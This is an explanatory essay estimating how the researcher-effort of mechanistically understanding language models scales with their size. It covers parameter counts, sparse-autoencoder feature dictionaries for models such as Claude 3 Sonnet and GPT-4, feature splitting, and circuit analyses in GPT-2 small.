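When the number of parameters rises 8,065-fold, an exponent of 1.6 makes training about 1.8 million times as expensive. If the effort needed to understand the model grows linearly with the number of parameters, it rises only 8,065-fold, so its ratio to the cost of training falls by a factor of 8,065^0.6, or about 220.

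In 2022 researchers at DeepMind revised the rule for spending a training budget, finding that developers should increase parameters and training text in equal proportion. The cost of training is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so under this rule it grows as the square of the number of parameters. Training the illustrative frontier model would then cost 65 million times as much as training GPT-2 small, and the cost of understanding relative to the cost of training would fall 8,065-fold.

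| Exponent b for understanding | Change in relative cost if training grows as N^1.6 | Change if training grows as N² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls 20,000-fold | falls 724,000-fold |
| 1 | falls 220-fold | falls 8,065-fold |
| 1.5 | falls 2.5-fold | falls 90-fold |
| 2 | rises 37-fold | unchanged |

Shah could therefore be right that effort grows faster than linearly but wrong that its share of the cost will grow. The share grows only if b exceeds 1.6 under the older rule or 2 under the newer one.

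The ratio falls only because training gets more expensive, however, not because understanding gets cheaper. Suppose a small model has the costs of Shah's image classifier, $50 for training and $2.5 million for understanding, and a large model is 8,065 times its size. With b at 1, understanding the large model costs about $20 billion, or some 80,000 researcher-years. Training it costs about $90 million under the older rule, so understanding is about 230 times as expensive. Under the newer rule, training costs about $3.3 billion, and understanding is only 6 times as expensive. With Shah's corrections at full strength, training under the newer rule would cost more than understanding, which would still cost about $20 billion.

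The ratio matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for both. Shah suggested that a law could allow very large training runs only for systems that people understand mechanistically, and that research to lower the cost of understanding them would make such a law more acceptable. Filan replied that if understanding remained extremely expensive, small savings would do basically nothing for the law's prospects, unless they happened to make it the most practical option.

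Developers don't follow either training rule exactly. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) point to gaps between scaling studies and how developers train models in practice. One is over-training, which means training a model on more text than the 2022 rule recommends for its size. Using ten times as much text makes training cost ten times as much but doesn't change the number of parameters to explain, so the cost of understanding the model falls tenfold relative to the cost of training it.

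### Parameters or neurons?

Filan argued that if the effort of understanding a model is to keep pace with the cost of training it, that effort can grow as a modest power of the number of neurons but not exponentially. Shah answered that he would by default use the number of parameters instead, because a neuron with a much larger input has more parameters and should be harder to understand.

Whether effort grows with parameters or with neurons makes a large difference. Suppose the illustrative frontier model has the same proportions as GPT-2 small, in which each layer has about 12 × width² parameters, where the width is the length of the residual stream. With 100 layers and 1 trillion parameters, its width is about 28,900 and it has about 11.5 million MLP neurons, only 313 times as many as GPT-2 small. But each neuron reads from and writes to a much wider stream, so it has about 57,700 weights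 instead of 1,536, or 38 times as many.

Counting neurons therefore gives a growth factor of 313. If we count parameters instead, the factor is another 38 times larger, or about 12,000, which is the ratio of the models' parameter counts excluding the table that converts tokens into numbers. The disagreement is over whether a neuron with 38 times the connections takes 38 times the work. Naming a neuron after the inputs that activate it takes about as long in a wide network as in a narrow one. Counting parameters, as Shah does, makes more sense for explaining how the neuron produces its response, since a researcher may have to account for each connection.

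### Are stored facts cheap to explain?

The most obvious reason to doubt an exponent of 1 is that language models use much of their capacity to store facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that ordinary GPT-style models can store about 2 bits per parameter, and mixtures of experts 1.4. Morris and colleagues later estimated 3.6 bits using a different method. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-2 small could hold 31 to 56 megabytes, and the illustrative frontier model 250 to 450 gigabytes. Storing one of about a thousand equally likely answers takes about 10 bits, or five parameters at the lower rate, so a trillion parameters could hold 200 billion such facts.

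A model probably doesn't need a separate mechanism for each fact it stores. If it recalls the capital of Portugal the same way it recalls the capital of Peru, researchers could explain the mechanism once and use a program to list the facts. The complete explanation would still grow in proportion to the number of parameters, but the human work would not.

Facts that are easy to explain lower the growth factor only if they take up a larger share of the larger model. Suppose facts take no effort to explain, and they fill half of GPT-2 small and 90% of the frontier model. That leaves 62 million parameters to explain in GPT-2 small and 100 billion in the frontier model, a growth factor of about 1,600. If facts filled 90% of both models, the growth factor would still be 8,065, because effort would fall by the same proportion for both. The shares in this example are invented, and the argument can't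 be settled without measuring the real ones.

Facts may be harder to interpret than they seem. If superposition holds, a model doesn't keep each fact in its own five parameters, and researchers would have to disentangle the entries before a program could list them. The effort also depends on how complete the interpretation must be. A secret password, or an instruction that applies only when a rare phrase appears, might be stored in the same way as a capital city. Ruling out such things requires examining every entry, and ARC's surprise accounting counts every bit of a lookup table.

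Evidence from 2026 suggests that how many facts a model knows depends much more closely on its parameter count than its skills do. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, tested 89 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Most of the questions came from public databases such as Wikidata or were generated by GPT-5. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Among models released between 2023 and April 2026, newer ones did no better than older ones of similar size. Two researchers who reran Li's analysis criticised much of it, but this result held up in all their checks.

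Over the same period, models of a given size also improved, often dramatically, on benchmarks of other abilities, such as programming. If each new skill needs explaining, a model of a given size takes more work to explain now than in 2023, and no exponent on the parameter count can account for that increase. The parameter count might still be a fair measure of the work if the newer models merely use the same mechanisms more effectively, but nobody has shown that they do.

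The amount of training text also affects how interpretable a model is. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* reports on families of language models that the company trained to be interpretable, using amounts of computation that varied by a factor of a thousand. The company measured four properties, including how well part of each model detects the right concepts. With a fixed budget, a developer can train a larger model or use more training text, and which was better depended on the property. The result doesn't yield a scaling exponent for effort, because Guide Labs measured properties of specially designed models and not researchers' hours. But if it carries over to ordinary models, two models with the same number of parameters but different amounts of training text could take different amounts of work to interpret.

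### Which count, and how large are frontier models?

For a mixture of experts such as *Kimi K3*, the growth in effort depends heavily on whether we count total or active parameters. With b at 1, the growth factor from GPT-2 small is about 22,600 if we count all 2.8 trillion parameters and 840 if we count only the active ones.

In Li's data, the total number of parameters is a better measure than the active number, at least for facts. Among mixtures of experts, the total accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the active number for 51%. The two researchers who checked his work thought part of this gap was an artefact, because most of the models had similar active counts, between 10 and 40 billion. Estimates of a model's size from its score were typically off by a factor of 1.49 for the total count and 1.69 for the active count. The researchers still concluded that a mixture with 600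 billion total parameters recalls facts about as well as an ordinary model of that size. A complete account of what *Kimi K3* has stored would therefore have to cover close to all 2.8 trillion of its parameters.

Neither number is public for most frontier models. Li used his relation in reverse to estimate the totals from the models' scores. His estimates were 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the two researchers corrected what they saw as his main mistakes, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion.

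One of the mistakes was in the scoring. Each wrong answer subtracted a point, so small models, which tend to guess, should have had negative scores on the harder tiers. Li wrote that he kept these negative scores, but his code raised them to zero. This made the small models look better and flattened the line relating score to size. On the flattened line, an extra 0.1 in score implied about 4.8 times as many parameters, compared with 2.3 times on the corrected line. This difference compounds for the highest-scoring models. The researchers also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The only accepted answer to one, about which country Cape Simpson is in, was Greenland, though there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica.

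They don't trust their own figure either, and present it mainly as evidence that the method is unreliable. Li's version also gave inconsistent estimates for the model Grok 4.20, with 110 billion parameters when it answered directly and 540 billion when it reasoned first, although reasoning adds no parameters. Their corrections narrowed this gap only slightly.

This uncertainty is tolerable for the effort formula. With b at 1, the growth factor from GPT-2 small to GPT-5.5 is about 78,000 by Li's estimate and 12,000 by the corrected one, a 6.5-fold difference. Raising b from 1 to 1.5 multiplies the growth factor by 110 even with the corrected estimate. If OpenAI published the exact parameter count, it would barely reduce the uncertainty in the effort estimate.

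## What if effort grows with the number of features?

Nobody explains a model one parameter at a time. What researchers hope to list are its features, such as "this text is in French" or "this line of code contains an error". If features are the natural units of a model's computation, an effort estimate is a multiplication:

effort = number of features × time to understand one feature

The scaling exponent is 1 if the time per feature stays the same. The formula fits the modular standard of completeness, which requires a checked description of every feature.

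Suppose a researcher needs five minutes to read the texts on which a feature is active and describe what they have in common. A researcher-year then yields 24,000 descriptions. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a dictionary with 131,072 entries on one layer of GPT-2 small. Describing every entry would take about 5.5 researcher-years, and describing dictionaries of that size for all 12 layers would take about 66. This is within the 10 to 100 researcher-years assumed for the baseline effort, but the agreement means little because the five minutes are a guess, machine-written descriptions could save most of that time, and the researchers chose the dictionary's size.

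### Why nobody can count features

If superposition holds, a layer can have many times more features than neurons. A sparse autoencoder can't determine how many there are, because its designer chooses how many candidate features it returns.

The dictionaries for Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, show how designers pick the number of entries. A model card from Qwen lists a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide and an "expansion factor" of 16, which gives 32,768 entries. Another team at Alibaba trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries on the same layers of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*). Both sizes reconstructed the activations reasonably well almost everywhere, so reconstruction quality doesn't show which is closer to the true number of features.

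In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) call dictionary entries "latents" to distinguish them from the features that the model itself is supposed to use. Counting entries is not the same as counting features, because one feature can take up several entries, one entry can mix several features, and some entries do nothing.

### Dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

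In 2024 two laboratories trained very large dictionaries on models they were then selling. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

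The OpenAI team trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens of text. Their autoencoder keeps the k largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising active entries. Only 7% of entries were dead with this method and two other measures to keep entries alive.

| Model | Entries | Live entries |
|---|---|---|
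| Claude 3 Sonnet, small dictionary | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, medium dictionary | 4.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, large dictionary | 34 million | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 15 million |

OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 has half as many entries as Anthropic's largest dictionary for Sonnet, but more live entries. If each entry counted as a feature, Sonnet would appear to have twice as many features as GPT-4 when dead entries are included, but fewer when they are excluded.

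Gao and colleagues also measured how the reconstruction improves with more computation. They express the error as a share of the error from always predicting the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is useless. The best error they could reach with a given amount of computation followed the curve

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084

where C is the computation spent on the dictionary as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4. At C = 0.00001, which is within the range they tested, the error is 0.24. If the curve held all the way to C = 1, a dictionary for one layer that cost as much to train as GPT-4 would still have an error of 0.15. No amount of computation would bring it below 0.09.

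A second fitted law covers dictionaries trained until they stop improving. When 128 entries may be active at once, the part of the error above the floor is proportional to the number of entries raised to the power −0.22, so halving it takes about 23 times as many entries.

The floor may exist because the activations contain unstructured noise, or structure that a list of directions can't capture. Researchers can ignore part of the error if it comes from noise, but if it comes from structure, even a complete list of features would leave out something the model uses.

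The remaining error makes GPT-4 much worse. When the team replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the computation. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting all the activations in the layer to zero. Setting them to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor dictionary gets a high score.

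The open releases of 2025 and 2026 covered more layers and models instead of making one layer's dictionary larger. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covered every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with up to about a million features at selected layers. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how models choose the language they answer in, used open dictionaries of between 10,000 and 100,000 features for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

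### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. To find out which concepts get a feature, they took 100 to 200 words from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They checked whether each dictionary had a feature for the concept, and counted how often the word occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training data.

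Frequent concepts almost always had an entry, and rare ones seldom did. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance was similar in all four categories, and slightly below one divided by the number of live entries:

live entries needed ≈ 1 / frequency of the concept

The largest dictionary has 12 million live entries, so a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens has a somewhat better than even chance of being in it. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion live entries, or 83 times as many. If 65% of the entries still died in training, it would have to start with almost 3 billion.

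This defines the number of features independently of the designer's choice, but only after someone decides how rare a concept can be and still count. To rule out a hidden response to a phrase that occurs once in 10 billion tokens, a researcher needs a dictionary ten times larger than for a phrase that occurs once in a billion. Researchers could instead train a dictionary on text in which the phrase is common, but they would have to know what they were looking for.

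The reconstruction can include a concept that has no entry of its own. If a dictionary has entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", the two together identify New York City. The borough test may therefore overestimate how much is missing. Such combinations also make the unit of work less clear, since a complete list of entries would not include everything the model can represent by combining them.

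Under this relation, the required dictionary size depends on how rare the concept is, not on the size of the model. If a small and a large model both represented every concept down to the same frequency, the growth factor would be 1. It rises above 1 only to the extent that the large model represents rarer concepts, which seems likely, since larger models can answer more obscure factual questions. If a concept has to appear a fixed number of times in the training text before a model represents it, a model trained on 1,000 times as much text could represent concepts 1,000 times rarer, and the growth factor would be about 1,000. In that case the amount of training text would be a better scaling variable than the number of parameters.

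### The cost of finding them all

Anthropic's researchers believed they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist, even in the one layer they studied. They wrote that finding all the features in all layers would take much more computation than training the model did. They considered this untenable and called for far more efficient algorithms.

We can check this statement using the illustrative frontier model. Each dictionary entry needs two parameters for every dimension of the residual stream, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. A stream about 28,900 wide therefore needs about 57,800 parameters per entry. A dictionary with 34 million entries would have 1.9 trillion parameters, about twice as many as the model itself, and dictionaries for all 100 layers would have 194 times as many as the model.

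Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Suppose the developer trained the model on 20 trillion tokens, and researchers train each dictionary on 40 billion, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Each dictionary is then trained on 500 times less text than the model, and training the whole set takes about 40% as much compute as training the model.

Training dictionaries as large as Anthropic's would not take more compute than training the model, but the dictionaries would be incomplete. With a billion entries per layer, each dictionary would be 30 times larger. If training requires a fixed number of examples of each concept, the amount of text must also grow by a factor of 30, and the compute by about 900. The whole set would take roughly 350 times as much compute as training the model. For GPT-4, the OpenAI team found that the text needed grows more slowly, as the number of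 entries to the power 0.65. That would reduce the figure to about 100 times, though the team notes that this relation must break down at some point because there would be too few examples for each entry. Anthropic's statement holds in both cases, as long as a billion features per layer is the right order of magnitude and nobody finds a method that needs much less compute. Both teams suggested borrowing the mixture-of-experts design to reduce the compute needed for dictionaries.

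Actual projects have used less computation than it took to train the models they study. The first Gemma Scope release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million entries in total, mostly for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. That is at least an eighth of the computation used to train the two Gemma models, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. They also stored about 22 petabytes of activations. For the second release, Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes and training over a trillion parameters.

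These are computing costs, but the effort formula is in researcher-years. A laboratory could pay for the computing and still have nobody to read the results. At five minutes per entry, describing the 12 million live entries for Sonnet's middle layer would take 500 researcher-years.

### Multiplying by the number of layers

One reader of the Sonnet paper extended the work to the whole model by assuming that it had 100 layers and that each would require the same work. Anthropic has not published the real number of layers. Multiplying the number of live features by 100 gives 1.2 billion for the whole model, which would take 50,000 researcher-years at five minutes per feature.

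Multiplying like this counts many features more than once. The residual stream carries information forward, so a feature that one layer writes into it is usually still there in the next. The same reader expected the work to look very similar from layer to layer, with subtle shifts in meaning. Lieberum and colleagues think many of their 30 million entries overlap.

The DeepMind team had the same problem when they built dictionaries that span several layers. They first combined entries from single-layer dictionaries, but some entries from different layers represented roughly the same concept. To fix this, they went through the layers in order, and whenever they picked an entry, they crossed off the most similar one in each later layer. If the average feature in a 100-layer model persists for ten layers, the 1.2 billion live entries represent only 120 million distinct features.

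Other problems raise the estimate. The 12 million live entries leave out the rarer concepts, and Templeton and colleagues suspect that large models spread some features over several layers. A dictionary for one layer would show only part of such a feature. Dictionaries that cover all layers at once could help, but their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained one type that covers every layer, but only for their two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

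### Does splitting ever stop?

Larger dictionaries also divide what smaller ones treat as a single feature, which researchers call feature splitting. Sonnet's smallest dictionary has one entry for San Francisco, the next has two, and the largest has eleven. If splitting continued indefinitely, the model would have no fixed number of features, and any count would depend on how finely the dictionary divided them.

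A larger dictionary both subdivides known concepts and adds new ones. For example, a group of entries about earthquakes appears in the two larger dictionaries but has no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Only the new concepts clearly add to the number of things to explain.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a definite set of features to find. They assume that a model builds each representation by adding up a few features from a fixed list. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, any shorter list that describes the representations exactly must use at least twice as many features on some input. The length of the list would then be a property of the model. They also prove that, under certain conditions, small dictionaries recover the most common features first, which fits Anthropic's results on rare concepts.

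The theory predicts that many entries of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. A test of this used dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries, trained on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the entries in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared between 26% and 59% of their entries.

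A match here means two directions lie within about 46 degrees of each other. This almost never happens by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it is a loose standard for calling two features the same. Embedding models also differ from the inner layers of a model that writes text. The true number of features remains unknown and is probably very large, according to the paper. In a less encouraging result for Sonnet, one reader found that only 7 of the 22 safety-relevant features listed for the smallest dictionary had a related feature in the list for the largest. Anthropic's lists were probably not exhaustive, so the largest dictionary may also contain relatives of some of the other 15.

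Peng and colleagues also suggest that splitting can reverse. In a dictionary with 512 entries, the entry for inputs beginning with "a" was active on 96% of those beginning with "ab". In a dictionary with 2,048 entries, the corresponding entry was active on only 24% of them, because a separate entry for "ab" was active instead. At much larger sizes, the general entry's activity on these inputs rose again. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries more active entries per input, so splitting may be mainly a side effect of forcing the dictionary to use too few at a time. The results for Qwen are consistent with this. With the same number of active entries, the 65,000-entry dictionary recovered the model's performance on attention outputs less consistently than the 16,000-entry one, and He and colleagues suggest splitting as a possible cause.

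Splitting makes the work harder even if it eventually stops. A researcher who described the entry in the 2,048-entry dictionary as "begins with a" would be wrong about three-quarters of the inputs beginning with "ab".

However, if features form a hierarchy, explaining them all may take less time than explaining each one from scratch. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs in one of their largest dictionaries, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Someone who understands the jazz feature presumably needs less than five minutes to understand the John Coltrane feature. Olah hoped that families like this would let one explanation cover many features, which would bring the scaling exponent below 1.

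### How many features can a model hold?

Since dictionaries can't settle the number, some researchers have tried to derive it from the size of the model. In a discussion of the Sonnet paper, commenters guessed that the model had about 70 billion parameters and a residual stream about 8,200 wide, and arrived at three very different figures:

- 8.5 million features, if the dictionary needs about as many parameters as the model;
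- 67 million, if a model can represent about as many features as the square of its width;
- 500 million, if the model has memorised 6 billion bits of information and each feature accounts for 12 of them.

The highest figure, 500 million features, may still be low. It assumes six billion bits, which is less than a tenth of a bit per parameter, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that models can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the same reasoning gives almost 12 billion features. The commenter who proposed 500 million doubted that sparse autoencoders would work at that scale and called 12 bits per feature somewhat optimistic.

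There is also a mathematical limit on how many features a model can compute with. A network can represent many features with very few neurons, but it needs many more neurons to compute with them. In 2024 Adler and Shavit proved that, for a broad class of problems, computing m features in superposition takes at least on the order of m × log m parameters. The limit therefore grows slightly more slowly than the parameter count. If the constant of proportionality is 1, GPT-2 small could compute with at most about 5.5 million features and the illustrative frontier model with at most about 29 billion. The constant is unknown, so neither figure is reliable by itself, but their ratio of about 5,200 depends less on it.

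This is a growth factor only if both models use the same share of their capacity. A large model may leave more of its capacity unused, or use more of it for precision than for additional features. The limit also applies to features in the mathematical sense, meaning separate outputs the network must compute, and those may not be the features a person would list.

### How far the growth factor moves

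Two pairs of published dictionaries give very different growth factors. A single team at OpenAI built one pair, using similar methods on one late layer of each model. The number of entries per layer grew from 131,072 for GPT-2 small to 16 million for GPT-4, a factor of 122.

DeepMind's pair also comes from a single team, and both models belong to the same family. Gemma 3 27B has 100 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 270M, but the team trained the same range of dictionary sizes for both, from about 16,000 to a million entries, so the growth factor per layer is 1.

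The illustrative frontier model has 8.3 times as many layers as GPT-2 small. Multiplying the per-layer growth factors by 8.3 gives growth factors for the whole model, if we ignore duplicate features.

| Basis | Per layer | Whole model | Researcher-years, from a baseline of 10 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma 3 | 1 | 8 | 83 to 830 |
| OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | 122 | about 1,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
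| Adler and Shavit's limit, if both models reach it | – | 5,200 | 52,000 to 520,000 |

The first two rows differ by a factor of 122, and neither measures how many features the models have. DeepMind used the same dictionary sizes for every model, and OpenAI wanted to show that its method worked at a very large scale. A fair comparison would count the dictionary entries each model needs to reach the same reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues did this for a series of models built like GPT-4 and found that larger models need larger dictionaries. Adding entries also reduces the error more slowly in larger models, so the growth factor rises as the target error gets lower. This is good evidence that the growth factor per layer is above 1 and that no single number describes it.

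### From a name to an explanation

Even a complete list of five-minute descriptions would not explain how earlier layers compute each feature or what later layers do with it.

One feature in Sonnet's smallest dictionary shows how much more work a good description can take. It was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program, so it looked like a typo detector. Templeton and colleagues then found that it responded to similar mistakes in two other programming languages but not to a typo in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, so they concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code.

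To see what the feature does, the researchers changed its activation. When they raised it on a correct program, Sonnet predicted an error message. When they lowered it on a faulty program, Sonnet predicted the output the program would have produced without the mistake. They suspect that many more features represent other kinds of errors. They didn't trace how the earlier layers detect the mistake.

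Even the descriptions are hard to check fully. The team could test whether a concept was present when its feature was active by having another model grade the texts. They had more trouble testing whether the feature was active whenever the concept was present, because an unbiased sample of texts about an abstract concept is hard to collect.

The most active features don't always have the largest effect on the answer, either. In one prompt, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to fill in how he feels. The two features with the largest effect on the answer "sad" represented a desire to be alone and sadness, while the most active ones included features for the word "alone" and for the "be" in "want to be". Features for dangerous AI and for machines becoming conscious were active when someone asked Sonnet about itself. The authors warn that this doesn't show that the model has bad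 intentions or is conscious, since it might use the same features to deny both. Researchers can trace how features affect an answer one prompt at a time, and attribution graphs extend this across layers, but a feature may have a different role in the next prompt.

If a proper study of one feature takes an eight-hour day instead of five minutes, the work on the live entries for Sonnet's middle layer rises from 500 to 48,000 researcher-years. The growth factor stays the same if features in the small model also take a day each. But features in a larger model may receive input from more features and influence more of them. The time per feature would then also grow with the model, and the scaling exponent would be above 1.

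## What if effort grows with the number of distinct behaviours?

Researchers who study circuits start with behaviours instead of features. They pick something the model can do, such as closing a quotation, and look for the parts responsible. If they could explain a whole model this way, one behaviour at a time, the estimate would be

effort = number of behaviours × cost of one circuit

This fits the standard of explaining a stated share of a model's performance.

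### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small shows how much work one behaviour can take. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gives the right name, such as "Mary" in the example about the drink, a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The researchers measured its performance by the logit difference, the raw score for the right name minus the raw score for the wrong one, which averaged 3.56.

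The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly changed the logit difference, then for heads that influenced those heads, and so on. They sorted the 26 heads into seven groups.

| Group | Role |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | detect that a name has occurred before, and pass on where |
| Previous-token heads | copy information about a name to the word after it |
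| Induction heads | use that information to detect the repetition by a second route |
| Inhibition heads | steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | make the name they attend to less likely |
| Backup name movers | take over when the name movers are switched off |

When the team switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads unexpectedly took over the copying.

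The team then tested the circuit's faithfulness by replacing every head outside it with that head's average output. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference. They tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checking whether the two still performed alike. There are about 67 million ways to choose a set from 26 heads, so they could only test samples. When they removed random sets or whole groups of heads, the circuit and the model still performed similarly. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found some where the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The model therefore does something relevant that the circuit doesn't capture. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well on faithfulness, so a good faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

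The explanation also leaves out the MLPs. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed any one MLP except the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones together. They didn't work out what those MLPs contribute, or why the inhibition heads attend where they do. The circuit did help them find inputs that the model gets wrong. Adding a sentence that repeats the other name ("Mary had a good day") raised the share of wrong answers from under 1% to 23%.

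Another GPT-2 small circuit relies mainly on MLPs. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. Seven attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLPs raise the probability of later years. This circuit recovered 89.5% of the model's performance. The researchers could not say conclusively how the MLPs compare the years. No single neuron makes the comparison, but the ten most important neurons in one MLP together approximate it.

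Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses a different tool on the same task and gives a somewhat different account. The company trained a network to approximate GPT-2 small's MLPs with sparse features, and found some that respond to larger numbers. But the most influential feature favoured years above about 60, and its effect didn't clearly depend on the start year. Another had an effect only for start years between 6 and 14, so other features presumably cover other ranges. The effort of explaining a behaviour therefore includes reconciling accounts like these.

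### Circuits that take a day

Much of this effort may come from the way ordinary models are built. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The team wrote 20 simple tasks and, for each one, cut each model down to the smallest set of parts that could still do it. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

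In one task, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The whole circuit has nine connections.

Gao considers such behaviours roughly as complex as the indirect-object task, yet their circuits use only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. A channel is one of the 64 dimensions of a head in GPT-2 small, so the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit contain 1,664 channels. Gao says people can often fully understand one of the new circuits with "a day's work". The team spent roughly one researcher-day on each of three circuits, which it chose because they looked simple.

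One researcher-year yields 250 circuits at a day each, but fewer than two at 0.6 researcher-years each, the earlier guess for the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small. This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the three circuits were easy ones and the day doesn't include inventing the training method, which is part of F.

However, researchers have to train these sparse models from scratch. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as ordinary models of comparable ability. If an ordinary frontier model cost $1 billion to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. The team thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

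They also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones, by training a sparse model alongside translators that convert its activations into those of an ordinary four-layer model and back. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. Without such a translation, the ease of finding a circuit in a sparse model is little evidence of how much effort it would take to find one in an existing frontier model.

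### How many behaviours does a model have?

One theory of how models improve with size gives a way to estimate the number of behaviours. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that knowledge and skills come in discrete pieces, which a model has either learned or not. A piece might be a fact or an algorithm such as addition. Models learn the most frequently useful pieces first, and the frequencies follow a power law:

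frequency of the k-th skill ∝ k^−(α+1)

A skill lowers the loss only on text where it is useful. If a model has learned the n commonest skills, its remaining avoidable loss comes from all the rarer ones, and adding up their frequencies gives

avoidable loss ∝ n^−α

The theory then assumes that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, C. A model with N parameters has room for

n ≈ N / C

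skills, so its avoidable loss falls as N^−α. This reproduces the smooth power laws that researchers observe, even though the model acquires each skill suddenly. For Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, the researchers measured an α of 0.083.

If n is proportional to N, the illustrative frontier model has 8,065 times as many skills as GPT-2 small, which is the ratio of their parameter counts. C cancels out, whatever its value, so comparing models by number of behaviours is the same as comparing them by parameter count.

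The number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters unless skills differ in size or something else limits their number. Rarer skills might be more complicated. If the k-th most common skill needed parameters in proportion to k, the total for n skills would grow as n², and a model with 8,065 times the parameters would have only 90 times the skills. Training text can also limit the number of skills. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, n grows as the amount of text raised to the power 1/(α+1), which is about 0.92.

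| What limits the number of skills | Growth factor at constant cost per skill |
|---|---|
| Parameters, with the same number for every skill | 8,065 |
| Parameters, with rarer skills needing more of them | 90 |
| Training text, if it also grows 8,065-fold | about 4,000 |

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same theory to models trained repeatedly on a limited text. Repeating the text doesn't add examples of new rare skills, so the text limits how much a larger model can benefit.

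The evidence for the theory is mixed. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks, and networks learned them one at a time, roughly in order of frequency. But on real text, the Pythia models improved gradually over several sizes on most tokens, so either many skills contribute to each prediction or the skills aren't discrete. The researchers say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the effect of parameter count well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls over training.

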